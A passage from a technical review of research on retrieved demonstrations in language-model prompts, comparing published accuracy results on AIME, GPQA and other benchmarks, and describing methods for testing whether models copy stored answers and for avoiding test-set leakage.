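| GPQA, R1-distilled 7B | 51.3 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| GPQA, R1-distilled 14B | 59.5 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
| GPQA, Qwen3 1.7B | 39.0 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

The method turned a loss into a gain for all three models. GPT-4.1 had the largest reported gain, rising from 34% to 48% on AIME, or about four more problems out of 30. But GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, and three rounds of written analysis would probably help it even if the example were useless. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained 2.7 points on AIME, less than one problem.

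Voting without any example did slightly better than the extended version on AIME, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the two need roughly the same number of model calls. They did not report results for Insight-to-Solve with an unrelated example, so the benefit may come as much from extra thinking about the question as from the retrieved solution. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, so it cannot be used for most of Larkfield's customer questions.

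### Strong models that did as well without examples

Medprompt, which added retrieved examples and voting to GPT-4, lost most of its advantage within a year. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on the same medical questions. With a plain prompt it scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 with Medprompt. Adding five examples significantly lowered o1-preview's score. On their other medical tests, examples made no difference or lowered the score on average, while voting over several answers helped every time. The model did better when the prompt told it to reason for longer.

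Nori and colleagues suggest that the similar examples confused the model, but they couldn't check this because OpenAI hides o1-preview's reasoning. The model also had little room to improve, since it missed only about 51 of the 1,273 questions without examples. Copying stored answers would have raised its accuracy only if they were right for the new questions more than 96% of the time.

Ordinary models also no longer need examples for school mathematics. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They first found that popular scoring programs for GSM8K marked some correct zero-shot answers wrong, because the prompt asked for the final answer in a box but the programs took the last number in the reply.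 Examples had appeared to help partly because they taught the model a format the programs could read.

After the scoring was corrected, eight retrieved examples did about as well as a zero-shot prompt or worse with all seven selection methods. Examples written by DeepSeek-R1 and by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model from the same family as the tested models, beat the traditional ones but seldom beat the zero-shot prompt. Examples did clearly help Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and the very small Llama 3.2 1B.

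Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples, but their error counts seem to show that this is too strong. In most of their tests, accuracy barely fell when they replaced half of the words in the examples with "XXX". On GSM8K, however, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 mistakes without examples, and adding eight examples corrected 92 of them and introduced 91 new ones. The total was almost the same, although the examples changed whether the model was right on about one question in seven. The model always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes, but any long addition to the prompt might have a similar effect.

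### Retrieved passages that raised accuracy

Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, reached a much more favourable result. They took 59,000 problems, about 90% of them mathematical, with reasoning traces written by Gemini 2 thinking. For each test question they retrieved three pieces of text and asked the model to use any helpful hints and strategies in them. They tried the traces in several forms:

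- **Full traces**, which averaged 1,641 words.
- **Chunks** of 512 tokens, cut from the traces without regard to content.
- **Rewritten notes.** A small, cheap model turned each trace into a list of steps, a summary of the key ideas, or a list of likely mistakes.
- **Final solutions** alone, without the reasoning that led to them.

One problem in the pool gives the probability of at most one tail in $n$ coin flips as 3/16 and asks for $n$. The full trace has 3,867 tokens, while the list of steps has 391 and keeps only the equation $(1+n)/2^n = 3/16$, the solution $n = 5$ and the reason no other number works. Producing all three kinds of notes for the whole pool cost $64.74.

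The test combined the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. GPT-OSS-120B is an OpenAI model with public weights. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Retrieved text | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Random passages from general sources | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| Nearest passages from GitHub | 91.7 | 76.7 | 60.0 |
| Final solutions only | 81.7 | 83.3 | 68.3 |
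| Full traces | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Chunks of traces | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Notes: steps | 91.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 |
| Notes: likely mistakes | 93.3 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| Notes: key ideas | 88.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

Chunks helped all three models. GPT-5's gain of five points is three more problems out of 60, and passages from GitHub, a site that mostly hosts computer code, produced the same gain. Arabzadeh and colleagues say they averaged eight attempts at each problem, but every AIME score in their comparisons is a whole number of problems out of 60, which such averages would rarely produce. If each score rests on one result per problem, a difference of three problems could easily be due to chance, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's increase from 32 problems to 48 could not easily be.

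Full traces did worse than chunks or tied with them in all nine combinations of model and test. The other two tests were GPQA-Diamond and a set of programming problems. Full traces lowered every model's score on GPQA-Diamond. Chunks raised scores on these two tests by only 1 to 3.5 points, probably in part because the pool contains little besides mathematics.

The final solutions lowered GPT-5's AIME score by three problems and raised the scores of the other two models. Arabzadeh and colleagues infer that the reasoning helps more than seeing a related solved problem. That fits the AIME results, but on the other two tests the final solutions helped Gemini 2.5 Flash more than the chunks did.

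The source of the traces also mattered. With traces from GPT-OSS-120B for the same 59,000 problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 45.0% on AIME, and GPT-5 fell from 83.8% to 52.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Weak hints should not lower a strong model's score by 32 points, so a technical fault seems at least as likely a cause.

Smaller models without long built-in reasoning benefited more from rewritten notes than from raw chunks. On MATH, the step lists raised the scores of four of them by 7 to 14 points, while raw chunks helped two and hurt two. This result needs some caution because every note ends with the answer to its problem, which a model could copy. The researchers removed pool problems that shared long runs of words with a test question, but a reworded version would pass that filter. The AIME results are safer because the competition published those problems after the pool was collected.

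### One related Olympiad problem

Short solutions written by people are another option, and Wen and colleagues tested them in a part of their benchmark called MathNet-RAG. It consists of 35 Olympiad problems, each paired by an expert with another real problem that yields to a similar idea. One asks for a proof that no positive integers $x$ and $y$ satisfy

$$(x+1)(x+2)\cdots(x+2014) = (y+1)(y+2)\cdots(y+4028)$$

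In the paired problem, one person multiplies a billion consecutive numbers and another multiplies two million, and the task is to prove that their results differ. The two problems share almost no wording, and embedding search rarely ranks even an equivalent problem first.

Seven reasoning models each tried the problems with no example, with the top result of an embedding search as the example, and with an example chosen by the expert. Each example came with its official solution. Both people and language models graded the answers. The table gives both grades as percentages, with the human grade first.

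| Model | No example | Retrieved example | Expert's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 84.8 / 82.2 | 89.5 / 87.9 | 97.3 / 89.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.1 / 73.2 | 92.9 / 70.5 | 87.5 / 76.4 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 / 87.1 | 75.2 / 81.8 | 86.6 / 85.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.4 / 73.1 | 83.8 / 67.7 | 83.2 / 69.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 / 46.0 | 55.5 / 50.3 | 52.4 / 56.4 |
| OLMo 3 Think | 45.2 / 49.5 | 54.6 / 45.6 | 47.6 / 51.1 |
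| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 15.1 / 24.1 | 14.3 / 19.6 | 16.7 / 30.0 |
| Average | 61.9 / 62.2 | 66.5 / 60.5 | 67.3 / 65.4 |

Most of the individual scores have standard errors of 5 to 8 points, so few single comparisons in the table are meaningful. The averages in the last row are slightly more reliable. The average score was higher with the expert's example than with no example under both kinds of grading, by 5 points and 3 points. With the retrieved example, it was nearly 5 points higher than with no example when humans graded, but nearly 2 points lower when language models graded.

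Wen and colleagues conclude that retrieved examples help less reliably because some are near-misses, but this conclusion depends on the language models' grades. According to the human graders, the search did almost as well as the expert on average, and better for four of the seven models. The graders also disagreed by 16 points about Gemini 3 Pro with no example, a larger difference than any example made to any model's score. There is no sign of the large losses that Wang and colleagues saw, although all seven models are reasoning models and each had a full solution in its prompt.

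### Examples inserted during the reasoning

An example doesn't have to come before the reasoning. Singh, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkRetrieve*, wait until the model has made its own attempt:

1. The model reasons about the question until it stops by itself, and then writes a provisional answer.
2. The system embeds the question together with this answer and finds the closest of about 310,000 solved problems.
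3. It inserts that problem and its solution into the model's reasoning, after the words "Wait, let me check again."
4. The model continues reasoning, and the cycle repeats until it has used up a budget of about 22,500 tokens. The inserted examples count towards this budget.

In one probability problem, a model first answered 1/6. When the system told it only to think again, it gave the same answer. After it saw the solution to a similar problem, it corrected its miscount and got the right answer, 1/3.

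Singh and colleagues used five small reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They compared the method with ordinary reasoning, with longer reasoning without examples, with three retrieved examples in the prompt, and with random examples inserted into the reasoning. These are the AIME 2025 results, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Longer reasoning | Examples in the prompt | Random examples inserted | ThinkRetrieve |
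|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 14.4 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.4 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 17.8 | 31.1 | 20.0 | 28.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.3 | 64.4 | 62.2 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.8 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 71.1 |

ThinkRetrieve had the best score for every model. With 30 problems and three runs, one point is about one attempt, so its two-point lead for the 8B model could be luck, but its 13-point lead over longer reasoning for Qwen3 1.7B probably isn't. Random examples did about as well as longer reasoning on average, and similar ones added another 1 to 8 points. ThinkRetrieve also scored best on GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH and a set of science questions, where the gains were smaller.

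To check whether the models were simply finding the right answer in the examples, Singh and colleagues excluded every solved problem whose final answer matched the correct one. Accuracy did not fall. This is good evidence that the gains didn't come from copying, but the test doesn't measure how often models copied a wrong answer or step. The researchers describe one such failure. When an example resembles the question but its solution differs in some important way, the model can settle on the same wrong answer in repeated attempts.

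Their pool also contained fewer traps than most, because they removed every problem with a cosine similarity above 0.90 to any test question, to keep the test questions themselves out. One test question asks for an angle between a square and a regular heptagon that share a side. The filter removed a problem with the same figure and nearly the same wording that asked for the exterior angle, which is the most dangerous kind of near-miss. A more useful neighbour stayed in the pool. The test question it resembles asks for $d$, the weight on $\sin x$ when $\sin^7 x$ is written as a weighted sum of the sines of $7x$, $5x$, $3x$ and $x$. The stored problem asks for the weights in the same kind of formula for $\sin^3 x$, where $d$ is again the weight on $\sin x$. A model that copies the stored $d$ gets 3/4, while a model that reuses the method gets the right answer, 35/64. Larkfield's pool would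 have no such similarity cutoff, so the pair about the opened filter would stay in it.

### Why the results differ

Model strength explains some of the findings. Cheng and colleagues found that older and smaller models gain from examples that newer ones don't need, and o1-preview had almost no room to improve on MedQA. But strength doesn't explain the main conflict. The models that lost up to 35 points on AIME had 32 billion weights or fewer, while the much stronger GPT-5 did no worse with chunks of traces and perhaps a little better. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both date from 2025, and a newer model that solves nearly all of these problems without help would have little to gain from examples and could still lose accuracy.

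**The length of the examples** is a better-supported explanation. Two of the studies tested Qwen3 1.7B. Its AIME accuracy fell with long R1 traces in the prompt, but was almost the same with three ordinary solutions as with none (23.3% against 24.4%). Arabzadeh and colleagues also built a second pool, with traces by another reasoning model, from what appears to be the same problem collection that Wang and colleagues used. When rewritten as lists of steps averaging 256 words, these traces raised GPT-5's AIME score by 5 points, GPT-OSS-120B's by 10 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 12. The problems in the pool therefore probably did not cause the harm. On GPQA-Diamond, all three models scored slightly lower with the same lists.

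Chunks may work better than full traces for reasons besides length. The encoder in that test reads at most 512 tokens, so the embedding of a full trace reflects only its opening. Searching over chunks can find a relevant passage anywhere in the trace. A chunk from the middle of a trace also rarely contains the final answer, so the model has less to copy.

**The wording of the prompt**, such as whether it presents text as a solved example or as a hint, seems to matter less. The full traces came with the same instruction to look for hints as the chunks did, but they didn't help GPT-5 and they lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score. Neither group reports testing the same text both ways.

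Evidence on **the quality of the match** is mixed. Singh and colleagues found that similar examples beat random ones, and the expert's examples in MathNet-RAG had the best averages. Wang and colleagues attribute the copying in their tests to close similarity. These findings are compatible if similarity in method helps and similarity in wording hurts, as in the two sine problems and the two heptagon problems. An embedding search can't reliably distinguish the two kinds. Insight-to-Solve instead has the model compare the questions before it sees the solution.

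**Limits on length** pushed the two main results in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues set one limit for the prompt and the reasoning together, so longer examples left less room for reasoning. Arabzadeh and colleagues limited only the output, usually to 16,000 tokens, so retrieved text didn't reduce the room for reasoning and could even save output tokens if it led the model to a shorter solution.

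That seems to have happened on one AIME 2026 problem about sets of integers. Without retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran out of tokens mid-sentence on all eight attempts. With notes on likely mistakes in its prompt, it got seven of eight right. The notes were mostly general warnings from other problems about sets, such as not to assume structure that the question doesn't state, and contained nothing close to a solution. The 53.3% this model scored without retrieval may therefore partly reflect how often it was cut off, and a higher token limit might remove much of the 27-point gain.

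Costs give a partial check on this. With the best kind of notes on each test, GPT-5 cost 15% less per question than without retrieval, even though its prompts were longer, so it must have written less. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the largest gain, cost more, which suggests that shorter reasoning doesn't fully explain its improvement. However, these costs are averages over all three tests, and the pattern could differ on AIME alone. Running the zero-shot prompt again with a much higher limit would settle the question cheaply.

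## How to test whether a model is copying

Most of the results so far are accuracy scores, which demonstrations can change without any copying. Five tests give more direct evidence of copying. They need a pool of question-answer pairs, test questions and ordinary access to the model, but not its weights.

### Answer with the nearest stored answer

This test leaves out the language model. For each test question, a script finds the nearest pool question and returns its stored answer, or takes a vote among several neighbours if the answers are labels. Let $Z$ be the model's accuracy without demonstrations, $R$ its accuracy with retrieved ones, and $V$ the accuracy of the stored answers alone. The share of the gain that the stored answers can account for is

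$$\frac{V - Z}{R - Z}$$

If retrieval raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and the stored answers alone score 75%, the share is 75%.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested how much of the gain from retrieval a vote among the retrieved neighbours' labels could match without a language model. They used human-labelled political texts, removed pool texts that also appeared in the test set, and gave the models 8 to 20 nearest neighbours as demonstrations. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, retrieval raised Mistral-7B's F1 score from 54.8 to 77.4. Retrieval helped a lot on two of the three datasets, and on those two the vote recovered 74% to 93% of the gain.

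A high share means that the neighbours' labels are nearly enough to answer the questions, but the model could still be reaching the same labels by reading the text. A better test for copying uses only the questions on which the vote is wrong. If the model gives that wrong label much more often with the neighbours in its prompt than without them, it is probably following them. A low share is easier to interpret, because copying can't explain a gain when the stored answers are poor, as with KATE's film reviews.

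### Give a retrieved pair a wrong answer

Here the question, the retrieved texts and their order stay the same, and only a stored answer changes. The count is how often the output changes to match. Some outputs would have contained that wrong answer anyway, so the test also needs a run without the altered pair. Let $f_0$ be the share of outputs that give the wrong answer in that run and $f_1$ the share when the altered pair is in the prompt. If the model copies at rate $c$ and otherwise answers as before, then $f_1 = c + (1-c)f_0$, so

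$$c = \frac{f_1 - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

If the wrong answer appears in 10% of outputs without the altered pair and 46% with it, the copy rate is 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4.

Halawi and colleagues counted how often the model chose the particular wrong label that the demonstrations gave to the test input's class. A fall in accuracy isn't a good substitute for this count because, as they point out, wrong labels can also make a model choose at random.

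Mishra and colleagues swapped pairs of labels, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", throughout the retrieved examples. Predictions moved toward the swapped labels. Adding the researchers' written definitions of the categories weakened this effect but didn't remove it.

They also tested the definitions without demonstrations, attaching each one to a different label. Mistral-7B followed the new definitions on only 3% to 13% of texts, and on all three datasets it more often gave the original label. When the demonstrations used the new labels too, the model followed the new definitions far more often. If Larkfield put a new returns rule in its instructions but left old pairs in the pool, the model might well follow the old pairs instead of the new rule.

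Following a swapped label isn't always copying. If every example labelled "assassination" now says "terrorism" and the reverse, the prompt contains a consistent rule that a model could learn. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) describes three versions of each prompt that help to separate the possibilities:

- **True labels.** This is the ordinary prompt.
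- **Shuffled labels.** If accuracy stays the same, the model is ignoring which label belongs to which example.
- **Arbitrary tokens as labels, used consistently.** Only a model that learns the pairing from the prompt can beat chance.

The paper defines the copy rate more narrowly, as the share of predictions that match the label of the last demonstration. With four equally common labels, that share would be about 25% by chance. Retrieval systems often put the most similar pair last, so the copy rate would mix the effect of position with that of similarity. Repeating the test with the most similar pair in another position would separate the two effects.

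The most extreme version puts the test question itself among the demonstrations, as Lyu and colleagues did. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) uses the same set-up with 5 to 75 demonstrations and also counts how often the model gives the right label even though the prompt attaches a random one to the same text. This count distinguishes a model that answers correctly despite the wrong label from one that doesn't copy the label but still answers incorrectly.

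For written answers, the altered detail should be one the model would not produce by itself. Larkfield could change "30 days" to "45 days" in the pair about the unboxed kettle and count the replies that mention 45 days. Nearly every such reply would come from the altered pair, so $f_0$ would be close to zero.

A high count there would not be a fault, though, because the model's only other source for Larkfield's rule is another stored pair. Copying a wrong answer is a fault when the model could have found the right one, for example by doing arithmetic, using general knowledge, or reading a policy elsewhere in the prompt.

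### Change the question so that the stored answer no longer fits

This test edits the new question and keeps the pool the same. Larkfield could replace "I opened my K2 kettle last week" with "I opened my K2 kettle last year". The answer in the nearest pair would still begin with "Yes", but the right answer would now be "No". Larkfield would then sort the outputs into right answers, stored answers and anything else. If the stored answer appears more often with the demonstration than without it, the model is copying.

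In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built such questions from 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset. Twelve doctoral students made two edited versions of each problem, one mild and one hard, changing the wording as little as possible. The original method still solves the mild version, with a different answer, but fails on the hard version.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three are in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and the probability that the first and third speakers both sit next to the second is 1/36.

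Embedding search nearly always ranked the original problem first for both kinds of edit, so a retrieval system would have shown it to the model. Huang and colleagues used the original problem and its solution as the only demonstration. They also tested a random problem from the same branch of mathematics. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | Mild edit, no example | Mild edit, original shown | Hard edit, no example | Hard edit, random example | Hard edit, original shown |
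|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 95.0 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.4 | 88.2 | 56.6 | 52.0 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 43.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 40.9 | 49.5 |

The gains on the mild edits must come from reusing the method in the worked solution, because the stored answer is always wrong there. Testing both kinds of edit is useful because a model that ignored the demonstration would avoid the harm on the hard edits but also miss the gains on the mild ones.

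On the hard edits, showing the original problem as an example did not lower accuracy for any of these four models, but many individual results changed. With the example, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had missed before and missed 24 it had solved. For GPT-4o, the counts were 41 and 31. Huang and colleagues attribute the new errors to the example misleading the model.

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. In 20 repeated attempts without a demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the round-table problem half the time, and o1-mini solved another of the edited problems 75% of the time. Running the test twice without a demonstration would show how many answers change by chance.

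A stronger test would count how many of the new errors match the stored answer. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues report this only for prompts without the example, so the paper gives $f_0$ but not $f_1$. In those prompts, 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors and 13 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 171 matched the original problem's answer. Some of these matches may come from training, since no demonstration was present.

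A model can also give an old answer from memory instead of copying it from a demonstration. *ReverseMath* (2026) reports on problems rewritten so that the solver must find a different quantity. On one of them, a model correctly calculated −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and changed its answer to 20, the answer to the original problem. Such errors seemed less common on newer benchmarks, which models are less likely to have seen in training. Without a baseline run that leaves out the demonstration, a test would count these errors as copying from it.

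Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found the same problem with easy puzzles in Chinese. One puzzle asks when two cars driving toward each other will meet. In the edited version, the cars drive apart and never meet. Across 25 model set-ups, scores averaged 52 points lower on the edited puzzles than on the originals, even though the prompt contained no example.

They then showed nine of the models the original puzzle and its solution before the edited one. Scores on the edited puzzles rose by 5 points on average, and by 13 when they also told the models to take the wording literally. The near-miss demonstration helped overall, perhaps because the models could compare the two versions, but scores stayed more than 30 points below those on the original puzzles. These models are from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may do much better, but the same test can be run on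 them.

Yang and colleagues apply the same principle with invented languages. In their prompts, a model that copies gives different words from a model that works out the answer.

### Measure shared word sequences

For long outputs, a program can count how much of the text also appears in the demonstrations. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, slide a window of $n$ tokens along the output and check whether each sequence appears anywhere in the prompt. An output of $m$ tokens contains $m-n+1$ such sequences, counting overlapping ones. If $h$ of them also occur in the prompt, the overlap is

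$$\frac{h}{m-n+1}$$

The same formula works with whole words, and these are three possible replies to the owner of the opened kettle, compared with the stored answers in the prompt:

| Reply | Three-word sequences found in the stored answers | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you can return it within 30 days of delivery." | 5 of 8 (63%) | Yes |
| "No. For hygiene reasons we cannot take back a kettle once you have opened it." | 10 of 13 (77%) | No |
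| "No." | None to count | No |

The right and wrong sentences have similar overlap, and the shortest reply can't be scored, even though it may be a plain copy of the filter pair's answer. Longer windows don't help. With ten-word windows, the hygiene reply scores zero because every window includes the one word the model changed.

Fang and colleagues measured how much seven models copied from the prompt while reasoning about arithmetic problems hidden in 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler. The prompts had no demonstrations, so the results concern copying from long contexts in general. In the shortest prompts, the share of three-token sequences that came from the prompt was 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. All seven models copied more as the prompts grew. At 64,000 tokens, the share was 29.7% for Claude and 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Over half of Qwen3.5-9B's ten-token sequences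 were also copies, which is very unlikely to be coincidence.

At that length, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 55% to 64% of problems right when less than 40% of its ten-token sequences were copies. Above that level, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while its reasoning grew from about 21,000 tokens to over 58,000. This is a correlation, and a model might copy more because it can't find the relevant facts.

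What the model copied mattered more than how much. DeepSeek-V3.2's correct answers contained more text from the passages needed to solve the problem and less of the filler. Fang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B with different rewards and tested it on four other benchmarks with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens:

| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Right answers only | 78.5 |
| Right answers, plus a bonus for copying relevant text | 73.4 |
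| Right answers, minus a penalty for copying filler | 72.0 |
| Right answers, with both the bonus and the penalty | 81.3 |

Some researchers want models to copy more. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) presents prompts that make a model reuse more of a source text so that it hallucinates less.

High overlap with a demonstration doesn't prove that the demonstration did harm, because a model that correctly reuses the three-step method for the unstable particle will also repeat much of the stored solution's wording. Low overlap doesn't rule out copying either. In the potato problem, GPT-3 repeated a mistaken step with different numbers. The measure is more useful for choosing which outputs a person should read. It also needs a baseline, such as the overlap between the same demonstration and an output that the model wrote without seeing it.

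### Split accuracy by how similar the nearest neighbour is

An average can hide the fact that retrieval helps only on questions that nearly repeat a stored one. Suppose that a fixed prompt scores 70% on every kind of question, and that the retrieved prompt's accuracy depends on the nearest neighbour:

| Nearest neighbour | Share of test questions | Fixed prompt | Retrieved prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
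| Near-duplicate | 30% | 70 | 95 | +25 |
| Related | 40% | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Distant | 30% | 70 | 61 | −9 |
| All questions | 100% | 70 | 75.6 | +5.6 |
| Without near-duplicates | 70% | 70 | 67.3 | −2.7 |

Retrieval's overall score is 0.3 × 95 + 0.4 × 72 + 0.3 × 61 = 75.6. Without the near-duplicates it is (0.4 × 72 + 0.3 × 61) / 0.7 = 67.3, so retrieval goes from almost 6 points ahead of the fixed prompt to almost 3 points behind it. If the other two groups keep their relative sizes, retrieval beats the fixed prompt only when near-duplicates make up more than about 10% of the questions. A system that used the fixed prompt for questions with distant neighbours and retrieval for the rest would score 78.3.

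The fixed prompt's scores need the same split, because questions that people ask often may be easier. The groups also have to be large enough. If the test has 100 questions, the group with distant neighbours has only 30, and its score of 61 has a standard error of about 9 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 3 points.

The near-duplicate group should be split again by whether the stored answer fits the new question. Suppose it fits 96% of the questions and the model gets 98% of those right. Accuracy for the whole group would still be 95% if the model got only 23% of the rest right.

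Splitting results this way is older than retrieved demonstrations. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three standard sets of factual questions, including Natural Questions. The sets' creators had divided the pairs at random into training and test questions, and no question appeared word for word in both. For 1,000 test questions from each set, people searched training questions with similar answers for paraphrases. They found one for 28% to 34% of the test questions, and most of these paraphrases differed by only a word or two.

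The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions. All of these methods had the training questions available, but none used demonstrations in a prompt.

| Method | All questions | Question has a paraphrase in training set | Only the answer is in training set | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, which reads 100 Wikipedia passages | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, which answers from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
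| BART, a smaller model that answers from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest stored answer, no model | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

T5-11B beat FiD on test questions that had a paraphrase in the training set, but did much worse on the others. Roughly two thirds of T5-11B's correct answers were to the paraphrased questions, which made up a third of the test. This overlap also helps explain why returning the nearest stored answer did so well in KATE's test on Natural Questions.

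Results can also be split by whether the right answer appears in the retrieved demonstrations. In *Meta-training with Demonstration Retrieval for Efficient Few-shot Learning* (2023), a small model generally scored higher on questions whose answer appeared more often in the demonstrations. But search methods that found the answer more often did not always lead to better scores overall. On SQuAD, the best method retrieved the answer for 11.5% of questions and scored 83.9, while another retrieved it for 16.9% and scored 78.8.

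### When to remove near-duplicates

Removing near-duplicates of the test questions from the retrieval pool is right when the aim is to measure reasoning, because a claim that demonstrations teach a model to solve new problems has to be tested on new problems.

Removal is wrong when the aim is to predict how a system will do in use and its users often ask the same questions. Larkfield's customers will ask about opened kettles every week, and handling those questions well is much of the reason for keeping the pool. A test for the shop should include repeated questions as often as they arrive in practice. It could also restrict the pool for each test question to pairs that were already there when the customer wrote, since a random split lets the system use answers written later. (This is an inference from how such systems work, and the papers here did not test it.) Reporting scores with and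 without removal takes almost no extra work.

Automatic filters miss many repeats. *Meta-training with Demonstration Retrieval* describes a filter that removed training questions if they had the same answer as an evaluation question and a Jaccard similarity to it above 0.9. Jaccard similarity is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. The filter found only four such questions. It would have missed one of Lewis and colleagues' paraphrases, because "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" share seven of nine distinct words, a similarity of 0.78.

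Filters that look for long runs of shared words, like the one Arabzadeh and colleagues used on their traces, can also miss paraphrases. For example, "Who led the conquest of the incas in south america" and "conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru" have no two consecutive words in common. A filter based on embeddings would catch more paraphrases, but it would also remove the near-misses needed to test for copying.

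*Meta-training with Demonstration Retrieval* also shows how much a leak can raise a model's score. When the researchers deliberately put the test questions and their answers in the pool, the score rose from 64.7 to 94.2 on biomedical questions and from 37.2 to 83.2 on textbook questions.

### Leaks that a text filter can't see

Some test cases share a source with examples in the pool, even if their wording differs. Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting is not enough*, analysed 21 recordings of surgeons and families discussing operations for children with scoliosis. A model labelled each stretch of conversation with behaviours such as explaining risks. In one set-up, the prompt included four labelled examples from other recordings.

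The 21 recordings came from 19 patients, two of whom appeared twice. The system excluded examples from the recording under test but not from the same patient's other recording. When the researchers replayed the selection, they found that the system had chosen examples from the same patient for three of the four recordings where this was possible.

These examples came from a fixed rule that favoured rare behaviours. A similarity search would probably leak at least as often, because two conversations about the same child are likely to be similar.

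Excluding every example from the patient under test still left another leak. Modenesi and colleagues had trained a second model, which combined several scores, on the first model's saved predictions. For 3 of the 19 patients, the prompts behind other patients' saved predictions had included that patient's labelled examples, so the second model had indirectly trained on the patient it was about to be tested on. The researchers could not say how much each leak had changed the scores, and they left the affected results out of their main comparison.

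Larkfield could have the same problem if a customer writes twice about one order and the two messages end up on different sides of the data split. Splitting by customer would prevent this. If the system reuses saved model outputs, the shop would also have to regenerate any outputs whose prompts contained that customer's pairs.
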